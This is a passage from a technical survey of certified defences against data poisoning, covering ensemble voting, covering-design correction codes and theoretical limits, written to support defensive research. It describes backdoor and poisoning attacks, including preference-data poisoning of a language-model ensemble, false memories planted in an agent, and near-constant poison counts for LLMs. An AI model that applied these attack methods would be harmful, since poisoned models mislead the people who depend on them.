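The defender can also keep the same subsets and change how the models vote. *Run-off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses two rounds. The first is an ordinary vote. In the second, each model uses the scores it has already computed to choose between the two leading labels.

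Suppose 23 of 50 models vote "stop", 18 vote "speed limit", and nine vote for other labels. "Stop" leads by five. If eight of the nine remaining models give "stop" a higher score than "speed limit", "stop" wins the second round 31 to 19, a lead of twelve. The certificate has to allow for attacks on both rounds, because an attacker might change which labels reach the second one.

Adding the run-off to Deep Partition Aggregation or Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 3–4 points, about as much as overlap did, and required no additional models. Using a boosted version of Deep Partition Aggregation, Rezaei and colleagues reported improvements of around 12–27% over the previous best results. In many cases their method outperformed the earlier ones with 1/32 of the computation.

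### Looking inside the models

All these certificates assume that one poisoned sample can change a model's vote to anything. EnsembleCert (Mohgaonkar and colleagues, April 2026) instead counts the flipped labels needed to change each model's vote, then finds the combination of changed votes that overturns the result with the fewest flips in total.

For example, suppose that five models all vote "stop", and that changing their votes to "speed limit" takes 1, 4, 6, 9 and 12 flipped labels respectively. An attacker needs three of the five votes, which takes at least 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 flips, so the prediction withstands 10. The usual certificate would be two, because it assumes that a single flip can change each vote.

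On CIFAR-10, the median correctly classified test image was certified against 219 flipped labels with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, which is the 26.5% advantage. On MNIST, it was certified against 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. When the parts are very small, a single flip can change a model's vote, so the new certificate is no better than the old one.

The calculation also gives certificates for a single model trained on all the data. On CIFAR-10, such a model kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flipped labels, while the 1,000-part ensemble that Levine and Feizi tested could certify nothing beyond 500. When the task was only to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, a single model still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at the point where the best ensemble had fallen to zero.

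These results apply only when the attacker can flip labels but not alter images, and the defender uses all the unlabelled images to prepare the features on which the models train. The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The models also need strong regularisation, which limits how closely they fit individual training examples. With weak regularisation, using more parts still improved robustness. A malicious contributor can flip every label it holds, so a certificate for 219 flips may cover several small contributors or fail to cover a single large one.

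### More training signal without more exposure

Overlap gives each model more to learn from. In 2026, Gosch and colleagues found another way to do this for graph networks, which learn from linked data such as papers that cite one another. Splitting a few known labels into many parts lowers accuracy, so to make up for this they let each model generate extra labels from its own part. The method first spreads the known labels along citations to neighbouring papers. It then trains a network on the enlarged set and adds that network's most confident predictions to the training labels.

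This typically restored the vote's accuracy to 70–80%. The models do not share their generated labels, so each original label still affects only one model. The method relies on linked papers usually belonging to the same class. It is also weak on the smaller networks when attackers can change both labels and citations. Those networks have only enough data for about ten parts, and the guarantees barely cover a single change.

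Their general certificate multiplies the number of poisoned objects by the number of parts each can reach. It is valid for overlapping subsets but gives them no advantage. If each sample goes to d of qd models, the certificate counts all d votes as corrupted for every poisoned sample. Both the lead and the damage are then d times as large as with disjoint parts. The gain in Finite Aggregation comes entirely from checking how those d models actually voted.

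Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, kept the subsets disjoint but assigned samples using risk scores instead of at random or by a hash. Each sample's score is based on several indicators of poisoning, and two alternative algorithms use the scores to distribute the samples. In their experiments, this was more robust than existing ensembles even with a moderate number of models, provided that the original training set was sufficiently robust. The data were tabular with two classes, and the attackers flipped labels without adapting to the defence.

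Such a method lacks the usual proof because its indicators score each sample relative to the rest of the training set. One poisoned sample could therefore change the scores of honest samples and send them to other models. An attacker who understood the scoring might exploit this, but Bena and colleagues did not assume such an attacker.

### Language models and larger datasets

The ensembles with thousands of members consist of small image classifiers. For larger models and datasets, researchers have used far fewer members and trained them on disjoint parts of the data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an ensemble of 20 language models based on OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Each model was trained on a separate part of a dataset that records which of two answers people prefer, and the models voted on every output token.

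The attack manipulated 10% of the preference data to make the model bring up a chosen subject. With Donald Trump as the subject, it succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against the ensemble. With Starbucks, the figures were 24.3% and 1.56%. At a higher sampling temperature, which makes the output more varied, the attack succeeded more often against the single model but less than 3% of the time against the ensemble.

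No certificate guarantees this success. A vote among 20 models can withstand at most ten poisoned samples in the worst case, and 10% of the dataset is probably enough to poison every part. The attack failed because it was much weaker than the worst case, and a stronger one might succeed. The ensemble also splits only the preference data, so it does not protect against poison in the language model's pretraining text.

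Voting on whole answers would be riskier, because honest models may word the same answer differently. *SMSR* (2026) measured this effect in a related problem, where an attacker plants false information in a language-model agent's memory. The defender runs the agent several times with different parts of its memory removed and takes a vote. In a small test with 15 trials, the attack succeeded 14 times when only identical strings counted as the same answer, because the poisoned runs repeated one specific claim while the clean runs split their votes among paraphrases. The attack succeeded twice when the defender sorted the answers from the same runs into categories before voting.

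Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, scaled image ensembles of up to 16 models to ImageNet, a standard photo collection with 1.28 million training examples in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. To save computation, they divided the width of each network by the square root of the number of models. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours on one graphics card, versus 5.3 hours for a single full-width model. Classifying the 50,000 test images took 78 to 119 seconds instead of about 14. Sixteen disjoint parts can certify a prediction against at most eight poisoned samples. A larger d would not raise that limit, but it would multiply the number of models to train.

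### Limits on any assignment

A better assignment of data cannot make up for a task that takes many examples to learn. According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, if accurate prediction takes n clean samples, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned samples in a training set of size N. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows how clean data are distributed and can insert and delete samples. The attack succeeds if it makes the prediction no better than a random guess.

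The argument behind the conjecture compares two possible worlds that require different labels for the same input but produce almost the same data. Suppose that the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between the two worlds. Wang and colleagues proved that a learner then needs on the order of 100 clean samples to tell the worlds apart with reasonable confidence. They also proved that an attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing 1% of the samples on average. In a training set of 50,000, that is 500 samples, or N/n with n = 100. After such an attack, no method can do well in both worlds, however it divides the data.

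They proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks:

- The learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match C groups with C labels. This takes on the order of C clean samples, and poisoning about N/C samples defeats any learner.
- There are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise them. The two quantities are then on the order of m and N/m, because only about N/m samples concern any given input.
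- The data of each class form a round Gaussian cloud. The number of clean samples needed grows with the number of classes, and also as the input gets closer to being equally far from the two nearest class centres. The tolerable number of poisoned samples shrinks in the same proportion.

The conjecture remains unproven for realistic tasks such as photo classification. A nearest-neighbour defence, which labels an image by looking at similar training images, seemed to be a counterexample because it tolerated many more poisoned samples than Deep Partition Aggregation when low accuracy was acceptable. But Deep Partition Aggregation became about as robust when Wang and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method for its individual models, so the advantage had come from a learner that needed less data. The conjecture leaves constant factors open, so it does not rule out gains as large as those from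 overlap.

Learning theory gives related limits on the error rate. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who sees the training set and the test example before changing a fraction η of the training samples. The limits depend on the VC dimension V, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. V is the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign labels in every possible combination.

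Earlier work had shown that the best achievable error is proportional to Vη if some classifier in the family is always right. Chornomaz and colleagues settled the case in which no classifier is perfect, for example because the labels are noisy. The attacker can then add an error proportional to √(Vη), up to logarithmic factors, and some learner keeps the added error that low. For V = 100 and one poisoned sample in 10,000, Vη is 0.01 but √(Vη) is 0.1, so noise makes targeted poisoning much more damaging. Both bounds become useless once η reaches about 1/V, which corresponds to N/V poisoned samples. This threshold has the same form as the Lethal Dose Conjecture, since the number of clean samples needed to learn grows in proportion to V.

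With noisy labels, only a learner that makes random choices can achieve this rate. An attacker can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 100% by poisoning a small fraction of the samples. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next toss will match the majority. The numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so an attacker who can alter 1% of the tosses can choose the majority about 95% of the time. If the attacker knows the next toss, they can make the learner predict the opposite. A learner that picks heads or tails with probabilities that change gradually with the count is much harder to manipulate. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that suitable random learners keep their guarantee even if the attacker sees the random numbers in advance.

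Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation require deterministic training, but their certificates do not contradict this result, because a certificate covers only inputs on which the models agree by a wide margin. If 50 models each learned from a different set of fair coin tosses, their votes would split almost evenly, with a typical lead of about seven votes, and the certificate would hold against about three poisoned samples.

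## How can the true label be recovered when most models are corrupted?

If every exposed model gives the same wrong label, the defender can recover the true label even when only one model is clean. The pattern of wrong votes then matches the attackers' columns in the code matrix, so the defender can check which of two competing labels could have come from k or fewer attackers. Qiao and colleagues introduced this method in 2021. It lets each model train on data from up to a fraction 1 − k/n of the contributors, far more than a majority vote allows. An attacker can defeat the method by corrupting only some of the exposed models.

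### Do backdoors reach every exposed model?

The method relies on full corruption, which Qiao and colleagues derive from two properties. Independence means that a backdoor takes hold in every model exposed to it, whatever other data the model was trained on. Determinism means that a triggered input always gets the same wrong label. The basic version of the method also assumes that clean models are always right.

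A single attacker could plausibly corrupt a model independently. Each model in the ensemble uses data from fewer honest contributors than a model trained on everyone's data, so the attacker's data make up a larger share. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor worked more reliably as the proportion of doctored images rose, and that it already worked at 10% of the training set. An attacker who is one of four equal contributors to a model can supply 25%. But in some cases Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings before training converged, which a contributor cannot do.

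For language models, the attacker's share of the data may matter little. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of all sizes similarly, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest.

Independence is harder to justify with several attackers. If two attackers each supply half of the doctored images that a backdoor needs, a model that trains on data from only one of them may be unaffected. How contributors take part also matters. If they hand over their data once, every exposed model receives the same doctored images. In federated training, attackers send a separate update to each model, so they can poison one and leave another alone.

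The digit experiments fit determinism closely. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger and trained networks to read one digit as another, for all 90 combinations. Each network gave the attacker's label on at least 99.9% of triggered images. Another attack was meant to change each triggered digit to the next one up, such as a 3 to a 4, and it worked more than 99% of the time. The wrong label in that attack depends on the image, but any particular image always gets the same wrong label, so determinism still holds.

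An attacker can also try to break determinism. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector on signs that had a yellow square and a randomly chosen wrong label, and it then classified only 1.3% of signs with the square correctly. They trained only one detector, but several models trained on such data might give different wrong labels, with one classifying a stop sign with the square as a speed-limit sign and another as a warning sign. Splitting the wrong votes helps a majority vote but not a decoder designed for exactly two labels.

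### Votes as sums of columns

Under full corruption, the code matrix determines how the models vote on a triggered input. If contributor j is the only attacker, the 1s in column j mark exactly the models that give the wrong label.

With several attackers, a model is exposed if any of their columns has a 1 in its row. Adding the columns with the rule that 1 + 1 = 1 gives the list of exposed models. This is called a Boolean sum. If $h_j$ is column j and A is the set of attackers, the sum is

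$$s(A)=\bigvee_{j\in A}h_j .$$

Models with a 1 in s(A) vote for the attackers' label, and models with a 0 vote for the true label. All the models agree on inputs without a trigger, because backdoored models behave normally on those inputs. In the digit experiments, the backdoor that swapped one digit for another raised the error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

The defender sees two labels without knowing which is the attackers'. Suppose three models vote "speed limit", "speed limit" and "stop". Writing 1 for each "speed limit" vote and 0 for the other gives (1, 1, 0). Doing the same for "stop" gives the complement, (0, 0, 1). One of these vectors is the sum of the attackers' columns, and the defender has to work out which.

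Group testing, which finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples, relies on the same sums. *FedGT* (2023) applies it to federated learning and uses a matrix like H to assign contributors to test groups. A group tests positive if it includes a malicious contributor. The tests directly identify which groups are exposed, while votes only divide the models into two camps.

### Three models and a lone dissenter

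In the overlapping matrix for six contributors, the contributors form three pairs, and each pair supplies data to two of the three models:

| Attacker | Column | Exposed models | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor 1 or 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Contributor 3 or 4 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Contributor 5 or 6 | (0, 1, 1) | 2 and 3 | 1 |

This is why the decoder can choose the minority label when two models vote "speed limit" and one votes "stop". Every column contains two 1s, so no single attacker could have produced the lone "stop" vote, and "stop" is the true label.

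If all three models agree, their label is also right, because a single attacker always leaves one model clean. The decoder does not have to identify the malicious contributor, and it could not distinguish contributor 1 from contributor 2 because their columns are identical.

The guarantee covers only one attacker, though it also holds when contributors 1 and 2 attack together, because they reach the same two models. But if contributors 1 and 3 attack together, their columns add up to (1, 1, 1), so all three models give the wrong label. The defender then sees a unanimous vote with no sign of an attack.

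### Detection and correction codes

Qiao and colleagues describe which matrices work by stating conditions on the sums of at most k columns.

A detection code is a matrix in which no such sum consists entirely of ones:

$$s(A)\neq(1,1,\ldots,1)\quad\text{for every set }A\text{ of at most }k\text{ contributors.}$$

This means at least one model is clean, whichever k contributors are malicious. Its vote then differs from those of the exposed models, so the defender notices the attack. The defender may not know which label is right, but can refuse to answer or ask a person to look at the input.

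In a correction code, no sum of at most k columns is the complement of another:

$$s(A)\neq(1,1,\ldots,1)-s(B)\quad\text{for all sets }A\text{ and }B\text{ of at most }k\text{ contributors.}$$

If the condition fails for some A and B, the same split in the votes could arise because the contributors in A corrupted all the models on one side, or because those in B corrupted all the models on the other. The true label differs between these cases, so no decoder can be right in both. If the condition holds, only one explanation is possible, and the defender can recover the label.

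Every correction code is also a detection code. If B is empty, its sum is all zeros and the complement is all ones, so the correction condition already requires that no s(A) is all ones.

The disjoint matrix for six contributors shows how a code can detect an attack but not correct it. Each model trains on data from one pair of contributors (1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6), so two attackers reach at most two models and the defender always detects the attack. But suppose models 1 and 2 vote "speed limit" and model 3 votes "stop". Contributors 1 and 3 may have attacked a stop sign, or contributor 5 may have attacked a speed-limit sign. In the notation above, s({1, 3}) is (1, 1, 0), the complement of s({5}), which is (0, 0, 1). With at most one attacker, the first explanation is impossible, and the same matrix is a correction code.

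For a small correction code, a defender can decode the votes with a lookup table. The defender lists in advance the sum of every set of at most k columns. For six contributors and two attackers, there are 21 nonempty sets. When the models disagree, the defender looks up the pattern of votes for one label and its complement. If the assumptions hold, exactly one of the two patterns is in the table, and the label it corresponds to is the attackers'.

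### How many contributors and models are needed?

Qiao and colleagues proved that a detection code needs at least k + r contributors, where r is the smallest number of contributors that any model trains on. Whichever k contributors are malicious, there must be a clean model that trains on none of them. That model trains on at least r other contributors, so there are at least k + r in total.

The data utilisation ratio r/n therefore cannot exceed 1 − k/n, however many models the defender trains. A model that avoids k attackers can learn only from the other n − k contributors.

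Reaching the limit takes many models. If there are exactly k + r contributors, only r remain after removing k attackers. The clean model must train on all of them, so it leaves out exactly the k attackers. A different set of k attackers requires another model, one that leaves out exactly that set. The code therefore needs at least

$$\binom{k+r}{k}$$

models, one for every possible set of k contributors. These models are also sufficient, because whichever k contributors attack, the model that leaves them out is clean. If fewer than k attack, at least one model is still clean.

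The table compares this smallest code with a majority vote. For a vote with a model for every subset to withstand the same number of attackers, each model must train on data from a smaller share of contributors than the last column lists.

| Attackers k | Contributors n | Contributors per model r | Models | Data utilisation | Majority-vote limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 67% | 50% |
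| 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 45 | 80% | 29% |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 120 | 70% | 21% |
| 5 | 11 | 6 | 462 | 55% | 13% |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 15,504 | 75% | 13% |

With k attackers, all but one of the models are exposed. In the last row, five attackers corrupt 15,503 models, leaving the defender with one clean model. If that model made a mistake, the true label would get no votes, so a practical decoder must also allow for errors by clean models.

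A defender can reduce the number of models by combining contributors into blocks. With six separate contributors, each model could train on five of them, a utilisation of 83%, but this would take six models. Grouping the contributors into three blocks of two allows the three-model code, which is the smallest code for one attacker and three blocks. This halves the number of models but lowers utilisation to 67%. Codes for larger numbers of contributors offer other trade-offs between utilisation and the number of models.

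### Building the matrix step by step

Qiao and colleagues construct the smallest code recursively from two smaller codes. Let $H_{k,r}$ be the matrix for k attackers and k + r contributors, with r contributors per model. Some models train on contributor 1's data, and the others don't.

A model that includes contributor 1 needs r − 1 more from the remaining k + r − 1 contributors. The rows for these models consist of a 1 followed by a row of $H_{k,r-1}$. A model that leaves out contributor 1 needs all r from the remaining contributors, so its row is a 0 followed by a row of $H_{k-1,r}$. Putting the two groups together gives

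$$H_{k,r}=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{1}&H_{k,r-1}\\ \mathbf{0}&H_{k-1,r}\end{pmatrix},$$

where the bold 1 and 0 stand for columns of ones and zeros. The recursion stops when k or r reaches zero. With no attackers to leave out, there is a single row of r ones. With no contributors left to include, there is a single row of k zeros.

For two attackers and two contributors per model, the upper half uses $H_{2,1}$, in which each of three models trains on one of three contributors. The lower half uses $H_{1,2}$, in which each of three models trains on two of the three. The result has six rows:

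$$H_{2,2}=\begin{array}{l|cccc}\text{model 1}&1&1&0&0\\\text{model 2}&1&0&1&0\\\text{model 3}&1&0&0&1\\\text{model 4}&0&1&1&0\\\text{model 5}&0&1&0&1\\\text{model 6}&0&0&1&1\end{array}$$

Each model trains on data from one of the six possible pairs of four contributors. Suppose contributors 1 and 2 are malicious. Their data reaches the first five models, so only model 6 is clean. The votes split five to one. The lone vote must be right because each contributor's data reaches three models, so an attacker could not have corrupted only one.

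If contributor 1 is the only attacker, models 1, 2 and 3 are exposed and the votes split three to three. A majority vote would need a tie-breaking rule, but the matrix shows which side is wrong. Contributor 1 reaches models 1, 2 and 3 and no others, so one attacker can explain their votes. Corrupting models 4, 5 and 6 instead would take at least two of contributors 2, 3 and 4. Any two of them also reach two of the first three models, which would then have voted with models 4, 5 and 6. Only contributor 1 can explain the split, so the label chosen by models 4, 5 and 6 is correct.

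If at most two contributors attack and the assumptions hold, the vote can divide in only two ways. One attacker produces a three-to-three split, and two attackers produce a five-to-one split. A four-to-two split means that either a clean model made a mistake or the attackers did not corrupt every exposed model in the same way.

### Adding a model trained on everyone

A defender can turn any detection code into a correction code by adding one model trained on data from all the contributors, which adds a row of ones to the matrix. If anyone attacks, this model is trained on poisoned data and votes for the attackers' label on a triggered input. The detection code guarantees that at least one clean model votes for the true label. So whenever the votes split, the added model's label is wrong, and the defender can choose the other one.

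The disjoint matrix with two attackers shows why this works. Contributors 1 and 3 can corrupt models 1 and 2, and contributor 5 can corrupt model 3. Before the defender adds a fourth model, these attacks can look identical. With a model trained on all six contributors, there are two possibilities:

- If contributors 1 and 3 attack a stop sign, models 1, 2 and 4 vote "speed limit" and model 3 votes "stop".
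- If contributor 5 attacks a speed-limit sign, models 3 and 4 vote "stop" and models 1 and 2 vote "speed limit".

Model 4 votes for the wrong label both times. Adding this model lets the ensemble tolerate two attackers while each of the other models trains on a third of the contributors. To tolerate that many with a majority vote among disjoint groups, each model could train on only a fifth.

The correction condition follows because every sum of one or more columns has a 1 in the added row, while its complement has a 0 there. The sum of one nonempty set of attackers' columns therefore can never equal the complement of another set's sum. If one of the sets is empty, the detection condition rules out a match.

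The smallest code doesn't need the extra model if r is at least 2. If a split vote had two explanations, one set of attackers would reach exactly the models on one side, and another set would reach exactly the models on the other. The code includes a model for every group of r contributors, so when r is at least 2, some model trains on data from a member of each set. That model would have to be on both sides of the vote, which is impossible. If the two sets share a contributor, any model trained on that contributor's data leads to the same contradiction.

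This argument applies to any detection code in which every pair of contributors shares at least one model. In the three-model code, for example, contributors 1 and 3 share model 1, contributors 1 and 5 share model 2, and contributors 3 and 5 share model 3.

When r is 1, each model in the smallest code trains on a single contributor's data. With one attacker and two contributors, for example, the two models vote for different labels and either could be wrong. A third model trained on both contributors' data would reveal which label is wrong, because its vote always matches the attacker's.

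### What the defender gives up

A correction code needs only one clean model, while a majority vote needs more than half to be clean. The defender can therefore give each model much more data, but must assume that the attackers corrupt every model they can reach. Each additional corrupted vote makes the attackers' pattern easier to recognise.

An attacker can exploit this by corrupting only some of the models it could. In the three-model code, suppose contributor 1 corrupts model 1 but leaves model 2 alone. On a triggered stop sign, model 1 votes "speed limit" and the other two vote "stop". The decoder treats the minority vote as correct and chooses "speed limit", whereas a majority vote would have chosen the true label, "stop".

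A puzzle about locks leads to the same numbers as the smallest code, and one of its solutions corresponds to a majority vote. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, quotes the puzzle from a combinatorics textbook by Liu. Eleven scientists want to lock documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Shamir states that the minimal solution requires 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

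Each lock corresponds to a model and each scientist to a contributor, and holding a key means that the contributor's data go to that model. Any five scientists must lack the key to at least one lock, just as any five attackers must leave at least one model clean. Any six scientists must be able to open every lock, so at most five of the eleven can lack a given key and at least six must hold it. The solution is the smallest detection code for k = 5 and r = 6, with one model for each of the 462 ways to choose six contributors from eleven. Each contributor's data go to 252 of these models, because there are 252 ways to choose the other five members of a group from the remaining ten contributors.

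Shamir called these numbers "clearly impractical" and replaced the locks with a mathematical way to divide a secret. But *Optimal Threshold Padlock Systems* (Dreier, Dumas and colleagues, 2021) showed that eleven padlocks are enough, with one key for each scientist. The device has a sliding bar held in place by a row of blocks, each with its own padlock. Opening a padlock frees its block, and removing any sufficient number of blocks lets the bar slide far enough to open the door.

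Counting votes has the same effect in an ensemble. With eleven models, each trained on a different contributor's data, five attackers control five votes, and the six clean models outvote them whatever the attackers do. However, each model is trained on data from only 9% of the contributors. In the code with 462 models, that share is 55%, but five attackers can corrupt every model except one. The defender can then identify the true label only if the other 461 models all vote as the code requires.

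## How many models does high data utilisation require?

If each model trains on data from half of the contributors, a code that tolerates ten attackers needs at least 2,046 models, and each further attacker roughly doubles that minimum. If each model trains on data from 90% of the contributors, each further attacker multiplies the minimum by about ten. These lower bounds come from the theory of covering designs, a branch of combinatorics that studies an equivalent problem.

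### Blocks of omitted contributors

A detection code needs at least one clean model, whichever k contributors are malicious. A model that trains on r of the n contributors leaves out the other n − r, which form its block. The model is clean exactly when its block contains all the malicious contributors, so every set of k contributors must lie inside at least one block. Mathematicians call a family of equal-sized blocks with this property a covering design.

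In the three-model overlapping matrix, for example, the blocks are contributors 5 and 6, contributors 3 and 4, and contributors 1 and 2. Every contributor is in a block, so the code detects any single attacker. No block contains both contributors 1 and 3, so the code can miss an attack by those two.

Some models may train on more than r contributors, which makes their blocks smaller. The defender can drop contributors from these models until r remain. This enlarges their blocks and cannot expose a clean model, so requiring blocks of equal size does not raise the number of models needed.

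The smallest possible number of blocks is the covering number C(n, n−r, k), which is also the number of models in the smallest detection code. A correction code needs at most one more model, because adding one trained on everyone's data turns any detection code into a correction code.

### Lower bounds

A block of n − r contributors contains C(n−r,k) of the C(n,k) possible sets of attackers. Covering all of them therefore takes at least

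$$m\;\ge\;\frac{\binom{n}{k}}{\binom{n-r}{k}}\;\ge\;\left(1-\frac rn\right)^{-k}$$

models. The middle expression is a product of k factors, the smallest of which is n/(n − r), and this gives the simpler bound on the right. The same ratio, upside down, limits the share of clean models in a majority vote.

For half the data and ten attackers, the simpler bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 models. For 90% of the data and three attackers, it is 10³, or 1,000.

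A stronger bound, due to Schönheim, is the best general one according to Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995), in *New Constructions for Covering Designs*, although another is sometimes slightly better. Suppose that contributor 1 is an attacker. Only the models that leave out contributor 1 can be clean, and their blocks must cover every possible choice of the other k − 1 attackers from the remaining n − 1 contributors. That takes at least C(n−1, n−r−1, k−1) models. The same is true of every contributor, so the ensemble needs at least n times that many omissions in total. Each model supplies n − r of them, which gives

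$$C(n,n-r,k)\;\ge\;\left\lceil \frac{n}{n-r}\;C(n-1,\,n-r-1,\,k-1)\right\rceil .$$

The defender applies this repeatedly, starting from the case with one attacker and rounding up at each step. For two attackers among twelve contributors, with six contributors per model, 11/5 rounds up to 3, and multiplying by 12/6 gives 6, compared with 5 from simple counting.

Rounding matters more when there are many attackers. With half the data per model, every factor except the last is slightly more than 2, so for ten attackers the successive values are at least 3, 7, 15 and so on up to 1,023. The last factor is exactly 2, which brings the bound to 2,046. This bound is twice the simpler one and holds for any number of contributors. For 90% of the data and three attackers, the same steps give 11, 111 and 1,110.

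### A design that needs no more than the minimum

With 1,024 contributors, 2,046 models are enough. The defender numbers the contributors from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number as ten binary digits. For any choice of one or more digit positions, half of the contributors have an even number of ones in those positions and half have an odd number. The defender trains one model on each half. There are 1,023 such choices, which makes 2,046 models.

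For any ten attackers, some choice of positions puts all ten in the same half, so the model trained on the other half is clean. Requiring each of the other nine attackers to be in the same half as the first gives nine equations. There are ten unknowns, one for whether each position is chosen, and nine equations of this type in ten unknowns always have a solution that uses at least one position.

This design belongs to a family that Gordon and colleagues describe, based on geometries with finitely many points. They trace the idea back to at least 1906. The design needs no extra model to be a correction code as well, because any two contributors fall in the same half for some choice of positions and therefore share a model. A defender with 10,240 contributors can group them into 1,024 blocks of ten and use the same 2,046 models.

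### Column duplication

Qiao and colleagues use a simpler construction for large n. They group contributors, as in the three-model code, and apply the smallest code to the groups. Members of the same group have identical columns in the matrix. Since k attackers belong to at most k groups, at least one model is still clean.

Each model leaves out k groups, which may contain at most n − r contributors, so each group has p = ⌊(n−r)/k⌋ members. A model must then include r₀ = ⌈r/p⌉ groups to reach r contributors. The code has k + r₀ groups and C(k+r₀, k) models. If the contributors don't divide evenly among the groups, some groups get extra members.

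Qiao and colleagues used two such codes in their experiments, both for twelve contributors, and called both optimal. One tolerates two attackers with six contributors per model. It divides the contributors into four groups of three and assigns a model to each pair of groups, which makes six models. This equals Schönheim's lower bound, so no detection code for these parameters can use fewer models.

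The other is meant for four attackers with four contributors per model. It has six groups of two and uses 15 models, while Schönheim's lower bound is only 11 (the successive steps give 2, 4, 7 and 11). Qiao and colleagues warn that column duplication may not be optimal when n is not a multiple of r, but that warning doesn't cover this case, since 12 is a multiple of 4. They accept the construction as good enough because finding the best code is NP-hard in general.

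The true minimum for a detection code of this size is 12 models. The tables of Gordon and colleagues mark this value as optimal, and it also appears in *Covering numbers C(n,8,4)*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Schönheim's bound is only 11 because its third step gives 7, while the covering number at that step is 8. Using 8 instead gives 12/8 × 8 = 12.

One way to build a 12-model code, using a method of Gordon and colleagues for combining smaller designs, is to split the contributors into a group of seven and a group of five:

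- Seven models train on contributors 1 to 7. Each leaves out one of the triples 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356, and trains on the other four contributors. Any two contributors appear together in one triple, so two attackers always leave a clean model. It takes three to expose all seven.
- Five models train on contributors 8 to 12, each on a different four of them. One attacker leaves a clean model, and two expose all five.

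Exposing all twelve models therefore takes five attackers, and four always leave at least one clean.

This design can detect an attack by four contributors, but it cannot always correct one. Suppose the first seven models vote "speed limit" and the other five vote "stop". The image may show a stop sign attacked by contributors 1, 2 and 4, who together reach exactly the first seven models, or a speed-limit sign attacked by contributors 8 and 9, who reach exactly the other five. Adding a model trained on all twelve contributors resolves the ambiguity. The smallest correction code for these numbers therefore has 12 or 13 models, so the 15-model code was not optimal.

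### How far from the minimum?

The gap widens quickly with more attackers. The table assumes that each model trains on half of the contributors. The binary-digit design achieves the minimum of $2^{k+1}-2$ models, but the number of contributors must be a multiple of $2^k$. Gordon and Stinson's *Coverings* lists the same values for three, four and five attackers.

| Attackers | Simple bound | Fewest possible models | Contributors in that design | Models with column duplication |
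|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 30 | 16 | 70 |
| 5 | 32 | 62 | 32 | 252 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,046 | 1,024 | 184,756 |

For most other numbers of contributors, nobody knows the exact minimum. With 100 contributors, ten attackers and half the data per model, Schönheim's bound is 2,644. From above, Erdős and Spencer proved that some covering design always exists with at most

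$$\frac{\binom nk}{\binom{n-r}{k}}\left(1+\ln\binom{n-r}{k}\right)$$

blocks, which is about 40,500 here. Column duplication, with 20 groups of five, again takes 184,756 models. Even random selection does better in this case. If the defender trains 60,000 models, each on a random half of the contributors, the probability that any set of ten attackers exposes all of them is below 1%.

For small ensembles, a greedy search often works well. At each step it adds the block that contains the most sets of k contributors not yet covered. This method produced about 42% of the designs in the 1995 tables. However, it must track every possible block and every possible set of k contributors, so it soon becomes too slow and needs too much memory as ensembles grow.

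A defender can also look up a design on the website *Covering Designs*, which collects the best known ones for fewer than 100 contributors and up to eight attackers, provided that each model leaves out at most 25 contributors. The site stopped accepting new designs after 1 March 2026 because it was due to close, but an archived dataset, *La Jolla Coverings Repository* (2026), preserves the collection. The designs guarantee only detection. A design also allows correction if every two contributors share a model, which the defender can ensure by adding a model trained on everyone's data.

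Many of these designs may be larger than necessary. In the 1995 tables, the best known design was at most 1.12 times the lower bound for two attackers, but up to 3.72 times for eight. Gordon and colleagues suspected that the lower bounds were closer to the minimum possible sizes than the known designs were. *Improved Lower Bounds* records that mathematicians have since raised hundreds of those bounds.

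### What happens as the number of contributors grows?

Qiao and colleagues make three statements about how the number of models grows with n. Each holds different quantities fixed.

**If the number of attackers and the share of data per model are fixed, the number of models needed is roughly independent of n.** Column duplication needs about k/(1 − r/n) groups, and if n doubles, the defender can double the size of each group and keep the same matrix. The exact minimum varies a little. For three attackers and half the data per model, it is 20 models with six contributors, 14 with eight, 17 with ten, 15 with twelve and 14 with sixteen, and it never falls below 14.

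Qiao and colleagues state that the number of models grows linearly with the number of contributors when the share of attackers and the number of contributors per model are fixed. Their construction achieves this only if r is at most p, so that each model trains on a single group. Otherwise the growth is polynomial. For example, if a third of the contributors are malicious and each model trains on data from four contributors, column duplication requires 15 models for 12 contributors, 45 for 24 and 861 for 120.

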